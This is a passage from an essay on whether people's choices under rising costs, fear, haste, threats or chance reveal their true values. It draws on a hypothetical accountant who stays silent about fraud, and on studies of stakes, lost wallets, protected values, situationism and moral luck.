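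The accountant's silence may be a poor guide to her values for the same reason. If half the Amsterdam students genuinely cared about protecting others from such research, and 15% of those who cared and 4% of those who did not would have filled in the form, then 9.5% would have reported the experimenter, which is almost exactly what happened. There would be a 79% chance that a student who reported him cared, but a student's silence would lower that chance only from 50% to 47%. The 50%, 15% and 4% are invented, and other shares would fit the results too, but if nearly everyone stays silent, we can't learn much from one person's silence about how she differs from the rest. An observer who feels sure she would have spoken up is likely to forget this and judge the accountant too harshly.

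## What happens to values as the cost rises

The accountant kept quiet when reporting the director could have lost her the job. She might have reported him if it had cost her only a week's pay, while a colleague who also kept quiet might not have reported him even at no cost. A test at that cost alone gives the same result for both. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know how each woman's conduct changes as the cost of acting rises.

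Researchers can't put one accountant through the same crisis at a dozen different costs, so they usually offer different sums to different people and compare the averages. These averages can mislead. Suppose each of ten accountants would report a fraud at any cost up to her own limit and at none above it. If nine would report it at the cost of a day's pay, six at a month's and two at a year's, the group seems to lose its honesty gradually, even though each accountant stops abruptly at her limit. The averages also don't show which accountant has which limit.

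### Sharing money with a stranger

Much of the evidence comes from two games. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much of it to give a second player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would give nothing in the first game and offer as little as possible in the second, but most people are more generous. On average, dictators give away about 28% of the money, and ultimatum offers in industrialised societies are between 40% and 50%.

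Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, combined 31 comparisons of offers made with smaller and larger amounts of real money, covering 3,233 participants. Larger amounts made almost no difference to ultimatum offers. Dictators gave a slightly smaller share when they had more to divide, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the shares were 25 percentage points, that would be a fall of 3.5 points.

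The fall was larger in studies that compared very different amounts. Larney and colleagues fitted a line to the dictator games, in which d is the fall in standard deviations and r is how many times larger the high stake was than the low one:

d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(r).

When one stake is 100 times the other, d is 0.44, or 11 percentage points under the same assumption. But this line is based on only 18 comparisons, and in half of them the high stake was $20 or less.

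The steady ultimatum offers could reflect caution rather than a sense of fairness that survives high stakes. A player who offers too little may lose everything, and has more to lose when the sum is large, so a selfish but cautious player would also keep making fair offers. Larney and colleagues suggest that such caution may explain why the two games gave different results, although the difference was not statistically significant.

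The second player's decision is more revealing, because refusing an unfair offer costs that player the amount offered. Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in north-east India with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, when a day's wages were about 100 rupees. Turning down a fifth of the total meant losing 4 rupees at the lowest stakes and 4,000 rupees, or 40 days' wages, at the highest. In earlier experiments, people kept rejecting unfair offers when the stakes rose substantially, but with these much larger sums, rejections fell almost to zero. Few people would conclude that the players who accepted had never minded unfairness.

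### Half of five euros and a fifth of a thousand

Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2021), in *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, asked Spanish students how much of a lottery prize they would give to charity if they won it. The students had to commit before the draw, and the researchers carried out their choices. Each student could win only one of three prizes, the largest worth about a month's income for a young person in Spain.

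| | €5 prize | €100 prize | €1,000 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of students** | 177 | 168 | 171 |
| **Average share promised** | 48% | 26% | 22% |
| **Average amount promised** | €2.40 | €26.19 | €219.88 |
| **Students who promised nothing** | 21% | 35% | 18% |

About 30% of students promised all of the €5 prize to charity, but only 2% promised all of the €1,000 prize. About 10% promised exactly half, whatever the prize. Giving everything to charity is common in experiments but rare in ordinary life, and Brañas-Garza and colleagues think the small sums experimenters can afford explain the difference. They could not explain why so many students promised nothing from the €100 prize. That group took part online, in the first week of Spain's pandemic lockdown, while the other two groups took part in classrooms.

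Promising part of a prize is also easier than handing over money one already has. The researchers did not tell the students their odds of winning, so a student who thought she had no chance could promise money without expecting to give any up. This may have inflated the promises a little, since students who were certain to receive €5 gave about 11% less than those who might win it.

Whether these students became less generous as the prize grew depends on how generosity is measured. The share they promised fell by more than half, but the amount rose about ninety-fold, and a student who gives away a fifth of €1,000 makes a far greater sacrifice than one who gives away all of €5. When people can only agree or refuse to give a fixed amount, they become less willing as the amount grows. In *Altruism costs*, participants were less willing to donate 600 Swedish kronor than 50, whether the money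 was real or imaginary. An observer therefore has to choose a measure before interpreting how generosity changes with the stakes.

### Stealing a jackpot on television

On the British game show Golden Balls, which ran from 2007 to 2009, two finalists who had met only through the show each secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each took half. If only one stole, that player took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, examined the choices of 574 finalists, 53% of whom chose to split. The average jackpot was £13,416, though half were £4,300 or less.

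When the jackpot was £500 or less, 73% of finalists chose to split it. That share fell to about 45% for larger jackpots and changed little above £1,500. In the game with the largest jackpot, £100,150, one finalist chose to split and the other took all the money by choosing to steal.

A finalist who splits gives up half the jackpot if the other player also splits, and nothing if the other player steals. If 45% of opponents split, the average cost of splitting is 0.45 × £1,000 = £450 for a jackpot of £2,000, and £22,500 for one of £100,000. The cost rises fifty-fold, yet about the same proportion of people accept it. Perhaps many people will not cheat a partner for any sum they are likely to be offered. But the finalists were also on television, and some may have split to look kind. A finalist who expected the other player to steal could do this without expecting to lose any money.

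The high rate of splitting at the low end is odd, because £500 was more than the median weekly wage in Britain. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts" because they are large in ordinary life but look small on the show. Before each final, the host drew attention to the highest jackpot the contestants could still reach, but chance usually left them with much less. In early episodes, doubling that maximum made a finalist over 12 percentage points more likely to split a jackpot of a given size. The effect faded in later episodes, probably because contestants had watched the show and knew what sums to expect.

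A sacrifice can look small for the same reason. The accountant might hardly mind giving up a £3,000 bonus in a year when her colleagues are losing their jobs, but resent it bitterly in a year when everyone else gets one. Two observers who tested her at the same cost, one in each year, could reach opposite conclusions about her even though her values hadn't changed.

Van den Assem and colleagues also recorded what finalists said to each other before choosing. Those who explicitly promised to split were about 31 percentage points more likely to do it, and nothing else predicted their choices as reliably.

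### Wallets with more money in them

So far, people have mostly given up less of their money, or given it up less often, when there was more of it. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, found the opposite with lost wallets. Their assistants handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, police stations and similar places in 40 countries, said they had found them in the street, and hurried away. Each wallet was a transparent case containing business cards with the owner's email address, a shopping list and usually a key. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, and the rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries.

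In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also handed in wallets containing $94.15. They asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading economists to predict the American results.

| | No money | $13.45 | $94.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wallets reported in the three countries** | 46% | 61% | 72% |
| **Public's average prediction for the United States** | 73% | 65% | 55% |
| **Economists' average prediction for the United States** | 69% | 69% | 66% |

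Cohn and colleagues explain the rise by weighing two reasons for returning a wallet against two reasons for keeping it. In simplified form, an employee returns it if

A + T > m + e,

where A is her concern for the owner, T is how much she would dislike seeing herself as a thief, m is the money and e is the effort of writing an email. A larger m makes keeping the wallet more tempting, but it also increases T, and if T grows faster than m, more wallets come back. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Concern for the owner mattered too, since employees were about 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key in it, which was of no use to anyone else. Fear of punishment seems to explain little, because security cameras and bystanders made no meaningful difference to the effect of the money.

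The result complicates any plan to test people's values by raising what they stand to lose. The accountant probably takes a greater risk by reporting a director who has hidden £10 million than one who has padded his expenses, but she would also find it harder to excuse her silence about him. If she reported the first and ignored the second, she would seem to become more honest as the risk grew, when her reasons for accepting the risk would have grown too.

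Later critics objected to judging honesty by whether people emailed the owner. In China, employees had emailed the owners of only 7% of the empty wallets, the lowest rate of any country. When another team repeated the experiment there in 2023, its researchers also went back for the wallets and recovered 78% of them. Most of the employees had evidently kept the wallet safe, though handing it to someone who asks for it is easier than tracking down the owner. Employees again sent more emails about wallets with money, but those wallets were less likely to come back with everything still inside.

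Tannenbaum, Marechal and Cohn, in *Additional Details for "A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures"*, reply that the second comparison is unfair because nobody can take money from an empty wallet. They simulated the Chinese experiment assuming that money had no effect on honesty, and the comparison still produced a statistically significant effect 41% of the time, rather than the expected 5% or so. They also found an error in the analysis behind the other team's main explanation, that people in more collectivist parts of China tend to keep a wallet safe. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A bizarre failure in the review process at PNAS* (2024), agrees about the error but takes no position on how honest people in China are.

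Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *Randomized studies in China*. In their online experiment with 1,052 people in China, an empty wallet aroused more suspicion of a scam, such as the owner claiming that the finder had taken the cash, than one with a large amount of money. If employees elsewhere had the same worry, reporting in Cohn's experiment may have increased partly because wallets with money seemed less suspicious. Hung and colleagues then handed in 660 wallets in Shanghai and Beijing that let the finder reach the owner through WeChat, which people in China use far more than email. Employees reported 59.3% of these wallets, although they contained no money. The researchers warn against comparing this directly with the earlier 7%, because the two designs differed, but the result suggests that many people had failed to report wallets earlier because they rarely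 used email.

Even $94 is a modest temptation, and receptionists often deal with lost property as part of their job. No one knows how many of them would return $10,000.

### Values said to have no price

Some people have protected values, which they say they would not trade for any amount of something else. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How serious are expressions of protected values?*, give the example of people who think no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, propose that such values come from rules about actions, so people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its consequences. For example, an accountant with a protected value of honesty would refuse to sign false accounts even if she knew that a colleague would sign them instead.

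Protected values are hard to measure by asking people to put a price on things. According to *What's bad is easy*, some people keep refusing a trade-off even when the cost or risk is almost nothing, and some have filled survey margins with long complaints about the researchers' insensitivity. Satterfield mentions respondents who answer zero in protest or name impossibly large sums.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange of something sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on an operation to save a boy's life or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned him for choosing the other needs, and they also thought less of him if he saved the boy only after deliberating for a long time.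 When he had to choose which of two boys to save, participants thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

If people condemn others merely for thinking about a price, anyone who wants their approval has a reason to say immediately that she has none. At the training day, an accountant who answered "it depends how much I stood to lose" might have been telling the truth, but she would have sounded worse than her colleagues. Saying that a value has no price is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

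Protected values seem to weaken when researchers probe them. Participants in Baron and Leshner's research said the amount of harm made no difference, but they were less inclined to treat a value as protected when the violation was small or unlikely. Baron and Leshner concluded that these values can change and are open to challenge.

*Response mode effects and moral values* (Irwin and Baron, 2001) reports five studies in which people's moral attitudes showed up more clearly when they rated how likely they were to buy something than when they put a price on it. The psychologist Art Markman describes one comparison in HuffPost. People with a protected value for the rainforest refused to buy furniture made from rainforest wood when the researchers asked them directly. When asked instead what they would pay for various pieces of furniture, some containing rainforest wood, almost all of them named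 a price for those too.

They may have paid less attention to the wood when they had prices to think about, so the second question didn't necessarily expose what they really valued, though a sceptic would say it did. Similarly, the accountant might refuse outright to work for a firm that hides its losses, yet name a salary for that firm if a recruiter asked what she would want at each of twelve companies. Her answer would not show that she had weighed honesty against the money and chosen the money. It would still be a reason to worry about her, because accountants usually come across a false entry among hundreds of true ones, with nobody there to point out the moral question.

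Other research suggests that protected values do influence people's choices. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that describing an environmental choice in terms of good rather than bad outcomes strongly influenced people with few protected values but had no effect on people with strong ones. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, people with protected values seemed to care less than others about how much good a choice would do, but only under one of two ways of measuring preferences. Some of their apparent rigidity may therefore come from how researchers asked the question.

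### Offers that make people angrier

If a person is willing to trade a value for material gain, a larger offer should bring them closer to giving it up. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments in which Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students considered imaginary peace deals. Each deal required their side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right to return. Among people who held it sacred, adding a material benefit to the deal increased anger and support for violent opposition. Opposition softened when the other side symbolically gave up something it held sacred.

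Something similar might happen at the accountant's firm. Suppose she has kept quiet for six months out of fear, and the director now offers her £50,000 to stay quiet. She may be so insulted that she goes straight to the auditors. But an observer who sees her refuse the bribe could easily overestimate how much she cares about honesty, since she had already stayed silent for months without being paid. The participants in the 2007 experiments were only reacting to descriptions. Nobody offered them the money, and they risked very little by saying they would fight a peace deal.

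Ángel Gómez, Atran and colleagues therefore studied people who had already risked their lives. In research published in 2017, they questioned fighters on the front line against Islamic State in Iraq and compared the sacrifices the fighters said they were willing to make with how they had behaved. The researchers argue that the fighters' devotion to sacred values and to their comrades, which they could put before their own families, explained their conduct better than a calculation of what they stood to gain or lose.

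This is some of the best evidence that people can hold on to a value at extreme risk to themselves. However, the researchers at the front could meet only people who had already accepted that risk by being there, not men who had professed the same devotion but stayed at home or deserted. So even if the fighters' words matched their deeds perfectly, we would not know how often such words are true from someone who has never been near a battle. The same uncertainty applies to the accountants who said at the training day that they would report fraud, until they find some.

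### Whether a price disproves a value

Suppose the accountant would falsify the books for £1 million. Many people would say she never valued honesty and had only been waiting for a good enough offer. Pettit's account of honesty partly supports this view, since he denies that a bookkeeper is honest if she tells the truth only because nobody has offered her enough to lie. Baron and Spranca's theory also supports it. If a protected value is a rule against signing false accounts, with no exception for large sums, then someone who would sign for a large sum does not follow that rule.

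But hardly anyone would have any values if this standard were applied strictly. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a person with a protected value seems to act as if it had infinite utility, and they doubt that the idea is coherent. Someone who placed infinite value on human life could never drive to the shops, because there is always a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and any chance of an infinite loss outweighs the convenience. Nobody can keep two such values when they conflict, either. If the accountant would never hide a fraud and would never put her son's treatment at risk, she will have to break one of these rules when the treatment depends on her silence. Baron and Leshner's participants tended to feel that such conflicts did not occur in reality.

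The kind of thing a person must give up to keep a value also matters. *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) found that some people are more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Most of us would probably judge the accountant less harshly for hiding a fraud to keep her son's treatment than for hiding it to buy a holiday home, even if both were worth the same amount of money. Pettit could accept that something weightier overrides honesty in the first case, but hardly in the second. So a person who gives up honesty for one thing may still refuse to give it up for another.

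How much someone would sacrifice for a value is a measure of how much they care about it. An accountant who would give up a year's salary to report a fraud cares more about reporting it than one who would give up only a day's pay. Both care to some degree, even though each would stop somewhere. Still, the sacrifice can be so small that the word "value" hardly seems to apply, as when someone would report a fraud only if it took less than five minutes. No particular amount separates a weak value from none, so an observer who has to answer yes or no must choose where to draw the line, and ought to say where it is.

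How much a person's willingness to take a bribe counts against a value they professed depends on what they claimed. If an accountant said that nothing would ever make her hide a fraud, a single offer she would accept proves her wrong. If she said only that she valued honesty, the same offer shows a limit to how much she values it now, though she may have valued it more in the past.

Her actual silence is even less precise evidence of her breaking point. If she understood the situation and followed her own judgement, her breaking point was below the loss of her job, but it could have been a day's pay or eleven months' salary. She copied the invoices, which suggests that it was above zero, because the director might have dismissed her if he had caught her. But she may have copied them only to protect herself if the fraud came out.

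## Why a choice under pressure can mislead

Someone who is frightened, rushed or threatened may misread her situation or act against her own judgement, so her actions can misrepresent her values. Which test she faces and how she responds on the day also depend on chance, and the test itself may change her values. Such errors can make her seem to hold a value she lacks or to lack one she holds.

### Fear and other strong feelings

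In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) calls fear, pain, hunger, anger, craving and similar states "visceral factors". When they are mild, people handle them sensibly, as when someone who is a little sleepy goes home early. As they grow stronger, they crowd out nearly every other goal, and at the extreme people no longer decide what to do, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel.

Strong visceral factors, such as hunger and thirst, narrow a person's attention to relieving the feeling, to the present and to herself. Interrogators exploit this by depriving prisoners of food, water or sleep until even the strong-willed betray their friends and families. Few of us would conclude that these prisoners had never cared about the people they betrayed. Loewenstein points out that visceral factors, unlike tastes, come and go with circumstances and imply no lasting change in how a person is disposed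 to behave.

The person judging is usually calm, which makes mistakes more likely. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, people who were tired explained past behaviour mainly by visceral drives such as fatigue, while people who were rested underestimated these drives, even when the behaviour was their own. So the accountant may misjudge herself too. On a quiet evening later, she may forget how frightened she was in the office and decide that she never really cared about fraud.

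But a test under fear is still informative. An employer who needs someone to speak up when scared learns little from what that person believes when calm. The accountant has also had six months, and her fear of dismissal, unlike a week without sleep, comes and goes. It may return whenever she opens the draft email, but she has had many calm hours in which she could have left the invoices with a lawyer or told her sister whose fraud it was. Loewenstein mentions people who put the alarm clock across the room because they know they will want to stay in bed. Similar precautions against her own fear would have been good evidence that she valued honesty. Her failure to take them counts against her more than a moment of panic would.

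### Students in a hurry

In December 1970, Darley and Batson had 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary walk one at a time to the building next door to record a short talk (*From Jerusalem to Jericho*, 1973). Before they left, an assistant told some that they were already late, others that the people next door were ready for them, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working for the researchers. The group sizes below are calculated from the percentages and averages in the article.

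| | A few minutes to spare | Expected now | Already late |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 8 | 22 | 10 |
| **Students who helped, or told someone about the man** | 5 (63%) | 10 (45%) | 1 (10%) |

About half the students were due to give a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass an injured man on the road and a Samaritan stops to help him. Several times, a student on his way to give that talk stepped over the man in the doorway. Questionnaires about the students' religious outlook did not predict who would help.

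Darley and Batson did not conclude that the hurried students were callous. Almost all of them later remembered the man as someone who might have needed help, but many had not realized this as they walked past. Others seemed to have decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. The students were hurrying because a researcher was relying on them to be next door, so they would have let someone down whether or not they stopped.

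The experiment is also very small. Its best-known result is that five of the eight students in the least hurry helped, compared with one of the ten in the greatest hurry. Of the 19 students preparing to discuss the parable, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the 21 preparing to discuss careers. That difference is not statistically significant, but 40 students are too few to show whether it was more than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that thinking about the parable made no difference, though people often retell it as if it did.

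Haste doesn't always make people less considerate. An earlier experiment suggested that people cooperate more in a game with money when they have to decide quickly. The Association for Psychological Science reports that when 21 laboratories repeated the experiment with 3,596 people, time pressure had no overall effect on cooperation. An observer therefore can't assume that a hurried person would have behaved better with more time.

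Among the 16 students who did something for the man, the questionnaires did predict differences in how they helped. Some accepted his assurance that he had taken a pill and only needed to rest. Others refused to leave, or insisted on taking him for coffee, while he grew panicky because the next student was due. Students who saw religion as a continuing search for meaning were less likely to insist. Darley and Batson suggest that people decide instantly whether to help, and that the situation largely controls this decision, while deciding how to help takes longer and gives personality more chance to matter. They thought of this only after seeing the results, but it is useful. If the accountant does go to the auditors, an observer might learn more from whether she tries to protect the junior clerk who typed the invoices than from her decision to go.

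### Acts under threat

Suppose the director finds the memory stick and threatens to have the accountant's son beaten up unless she signs the false accounts. She signs. We can learn almost nothing about her attitude to fraud from her signature. The law also makes allowances for such pressure. Someone who signs a contract under a threat like this can usually get out of it, and many legal systems excuse some crimes committed under threat of death or serious injury. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model for criminal law, the test is whether "a person of reasonable firmness" in the same situation would have been unable to resist.

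Courts use this standard to decide whom to punish, but it also makes sense as a rule about evidence. We learn little about a person from seeing them do what nearly everyone would do, as with the students' silence in Amsterdam. The legal excuse is narrow, however. A threat of being fired would not normally count as duress in criminal law, although it could easily silence an accountant who values honesty.

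Aristotle discusses a ship's captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm. The captain acts deliberately, and any sensible person would do the same, but nobody throws cargo away for its own sake. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, though closer to voluntary ones. The captain's choice shows that he would rather lose the cargo than the crew, but not that he thought the cargo worthless. Likewise, the accountant's signature shows that she puts her son's safety above honest accounts, as most honest parents would.

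A person may also want to do what someone else is forcing him to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes an experiment in which people read about a man whom armed hijackers force to kill his wife's lover. He has no choice, but in one version he is horrified and in the other he welcomes the opportunity. Participants held him more responsible when he welcomed it. They had read how he felt, but someone who saw only the killing could not have known whether he wanted to do it.

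Threats can also make good conduct hard to interpret. If the accountant would go to prison for failing to report the fraud, someone who only professed to value honesty would report it too. Defying a threat reveals much more. If she refuses to sign even though she believes the director will carry out his threat, she must care a great deal about something, though it might be her pride rather than honest accounts.

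### Whether circumstances matter more than character

A threat is an obvious reason to act out of character. In the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that trivial features of a situation can have large effects too. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) opens with a 1972 experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of the 16 callers who had just found a dime in the coin slot, 14 helped her pick them up, but only one of the 25 who had found nothing did. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise.

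Doris and Harman reason that if most people were compassionate, they would help in many different situations where help was needed, without first finding a dime. Since people do not behave like this, Doris and Harman conclude that most lack compassion in the traditional sense, and they expect the same to be true of other virtues. This position, called situationism, allows that people differ, and Doris accepts that they have "local" traits, which show up reliably in one narrow kind of situation. The accountant might always be honest about her expenses and never about her superiors. If so, there is no general answer to whether she values honesty. Doris adds that the safest prediction is often that a person will do what most others do in the same situation.

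Some critics question the experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports problems replicating the dime study, although many other studies have found that mood affects helping. It also describes an analysis of security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in about 91% of the time, which sounds much better than the laboratory results, but most individuals still did nothing. The average incident had about 16 bystanders, and fewer than four of them stepped in.

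Situations may also influence behavior less than they seem to. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, outlines the situationist claim that there is a low limit to how well any personality measure can predict behavior. Psychologists have often put that limit at a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Yet the correlation between hurry and helping among the seminary students was only −0.37. Knowing how rushed a student was would have predicted helping about as well as a good personality measure, though the measures Darley and Batson used predicted almost nothing.

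The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver accept that morally irrelevant details influence people, but in a 2005 article they explain this influence by what people think and feel. Someone who hears cries while sitting beside a calm stranger, for example, worries about looking foolish if nothing is wrong. Sabini and Silver think people don't realise how powerful the fear of embarrassment is. If they are right, the accountant might stay silent in a meeting because everyone else is nodding at the figures, and afterwards sincerely give some other reason.

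In *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004), Rachana Kamtekar objects that situationists test for isolated habits of behaving in stereotyped ways, whereas character in traditional virtue ethics concerns how all of a person's desires, beliefs and goals fit together. Conduct that seems inconsistent to an observer may make sense given those goals. An accountant who reports a dishonest supplier but not a director may have followed the same rule both times, to be honest unless it endangers her son.

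This works for the accountant, and perhaps for the seminary students who thought they should keep an appointment, but it works badly for the phone booth experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would be odd to justify walking past someone's scattered papers by saying one hadn't found a dime.

Piovarchy (2022), in *Situationism and trait-eliciting situations*, argues that some of the famous experiments were not fair tests of character. Stress, ambiguity and unfamiliar surroundings make it harder for people to recognise reasons and respond to them, so a failure in such conditions may reflect a reduced capacity instead of a bad trait. This is a good reason to judge the participants leniently. It helps less in judging the accountant, because discovering a fraud is usually stressful, ambiguous and unfamiliar. If those conditions always disqualified a test, hardly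 any real crisis would count as evidence of anyone's character.

The philosopher Christian Miller thinks that most people have traits that operate across many kinds of situation, but that these traits mix good and bad dispositions and so are neither virtues nor vices. The accountant might readily correct her own mistakes and answer direct questions truthfully, yet avoid any conflict with a person who has power over her. The psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues found patterns of this sort at a summer camp, where children often differed in the kind of situation that made them aggressive, such as teasing by other children or a warning from an adult. Miller's view fits what we know of the accountant, who copied the invoices and then told nobody. It also suggests that sorting people into those who hold a value and those who pretend to is too crude, and that an observer would do better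 to find out which situations bring out the accountant's honesty.

### Which test a person happens to meet

The accountant's former classmate also said at a training day that she would report any fraud. She then worked for thirty years at a firm where there was none, and retired with a spotless record. Because she never faced the choice, her record doesn't show whether she would have reported fraud or kept quiet as the accountant did.

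In his 1979 essay on moral luck, the philosopher Thomas Nagel calls this kind of chance "luck in one's circumstances." His example is Nazi Germany, where ordinary citizens could have acted heroically by opposing the regime, and most failed to. People in other countries never faced that test, and many might have done no better. Nagel imagines a man who emigrates to Argentina on business in 1930 and lives there harmlessly, but who would have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed. We blame the officer for what he did but not the emigrant for what he would have done, although the difference between them is a matter of luck.

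Some philosophers, including Norvin Richards, reply that luck affects only what other people can know. On this view, the emigrant may deserve the same judgement as the officer, but nobody has the evidence to make it. The reply seems correct about values, whether or not it is correct about blame. The classmate does not value honesty more than the accountant does merely because the classmate never came across a fraud.

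Luck can also give two people with the same values opposite records. Suppose two accountants would each give up to six months' salary to report a fraud. One finds a fraud she can report with nothing worse than an awkward week, while the other finds one that would end her career if she reported it. The first reports the fraud and becomes known for her integrity, while the second becomes known for staying silent. An observer can compare them fairly only by considering what each stood to lose.

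But luck only partly determines which tests a person faces. The accountant's classmate may have turned down a better-paid job because she distrusted the firm's directors, or she may have deliberately avoided looking closely at anyone's invoices. Both choices would have helped keep her record clean, but they suggest very different things about her.

### How little one choice can show

In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. A child who was honest in one situation was not especially likely to be honest in the next, a result Darley and Batson mention as a precedent for their own. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was about 0.23. Many psychologists concluded from this that there is no general trait of honesty.

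A low correlation between single acts does not prove that. Suppose each choice reflects a stable tendency together with influences peculiar to the occasion, such as a headache or a rude remark. Let r be the reliability of one choice, meaning how strongly it correlates with another choice of the same kind. If the passing influences are unrelated from one occasion to the next, they tend to cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k choices:

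kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.25, a quarter of the variation between people's single choices comes from their stable tendencies, and the rest comes from the occasion.

| Number of choices (k) | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 / 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 / 1.75 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 3 / 3.75 | 0.80 |

In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein published evidence that averaging has this effect on real behaviour. He collected daily records of students' feelings and behaviour. A student's record for one day usually correlated only weakly with another day's, but when Epstein averaged the records over many days, the correlations often rose to about 0.8. He concluded that people are quite consistent over time and that researchers had missed this because they studied single acts.

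Averaging a person's choices makes an observer more certain about her general tendency, but it helps less in predicting her next choice. If one choice has a reliability of 0.25, an average of twelve correlates with a thirteenth at only about 0.45, compared with 0.25 for a single earlier choice. The correlation stays this low because something temporary, such as a headache or a rude remark, may also affect the thirteenth choice.

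Twelve suitable choices are also hard to find, since most accountants will not discover twelve major frauds in a career. The observer could look at twelve expense claims instead, but the formula applies only to choices of the same kind, and honesty over a train fare may have little to do with honesty that gets someone fired. Averaging doesn't remove an influence that never changes, such as the accountant's worry about her son's insurance.

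Even with a reliability of 0.25, the observer should still give her silence some weight. Six months of silence may also count for more than a single act, since she has renewed the decision on many days and in different moods. Each day shouldn't count as a new test, but a bad day could explain an hour's silence much more easily than six months of it.

### Tests that change what they measure

Averaging makes sense only if there is a stable tendency to discover. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. In experiments they published in 1971, people considered pairs of bets such as these:

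- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average, the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. They seemed to focus mainly on the chances of winning when they chose, and to start from the $16 when they named a price. If neither answer is a mistake about an existing ranking, people may have formed a ranking only in response to the question.

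*Unstable values in lifesaving decisions* (Dickert and Slovic, 2011) extends this idea from preferences to values. Most people would agree that every life is equally valuable, which implies that they should give twice as much to save twice as many people. In practice, each additional person at risk adds less to what they give, and in some studies they give most when only one person is in danger. Dickert and Slovic attribute this largely to feelings, which depend on how easily people can picture the victims and keep their attention on them. In their own research, participants felt less sympathy for a starving child once the child's face was out of view.

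They also propose that people decide whether to help based on how they feel about themselves, for example how much better they will feel afterwards, and then decide how much to give based on how they feel about the victims. An observer who looks only at whether someone donated might therefore be measuring something different from one who looks at the amount.

Dickert and Slovic conclude that people do not hold stable values for saving lives. Their evidence also fits the less drastic explanation that people steadily value every life but respond more strongly to what they can see. They also note that psychologists often regard core values as fairly stable but the trade-offs between them as poorly defined. The accountant may have valued both honesty and her son's health for years without ever having to rank them. If so, she had no ranking for the training day to reveal, and had to work one out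 when she found the false sales. She might have decided differently if she had first met a pensioner who stood to lose his savings in the fraud.

A choice can also change a person's values. In a 1958 study, the psychologist Judson Mills gave schoolchildren a chance to cheat in a contest and asked for their views on cheating before and after. Those who had cheated tended to become more lenient, and those who had resisted tended to become stricter. After six months of silence, the accountant may have persuaded herself that a few invented sales do little harm. An observer who questioned her now might conclude that she kept quiet because she had never cared about fraud, when keeping quiet was part of what made her indifferent.

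A test can also create or remove the disposition it is meant to detect. A wire is live if it will give off current when a conductor touches it. In 1994 C. B. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Anyone who tested the wire would wrongly conclude that it had been live all along. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched, so that a tester would wrongly conclude that it had been dead.

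The accountant could resemble the reversed case if she was disposed to report fraud until the shock of finding it destroyed that disposition. A timid colleague could resemble the original case if she had no such disposition until she saw the false invoices and grew so angry that she went straight to the auditors. A disposition can also be blocked without being destroyed. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, although it will not break if dropped. If fear is only blocking the accountant's disposition to report, the disposition should show again as soon as she feels safe, but if the shock destroyed it, feeling safe may not bring it back.

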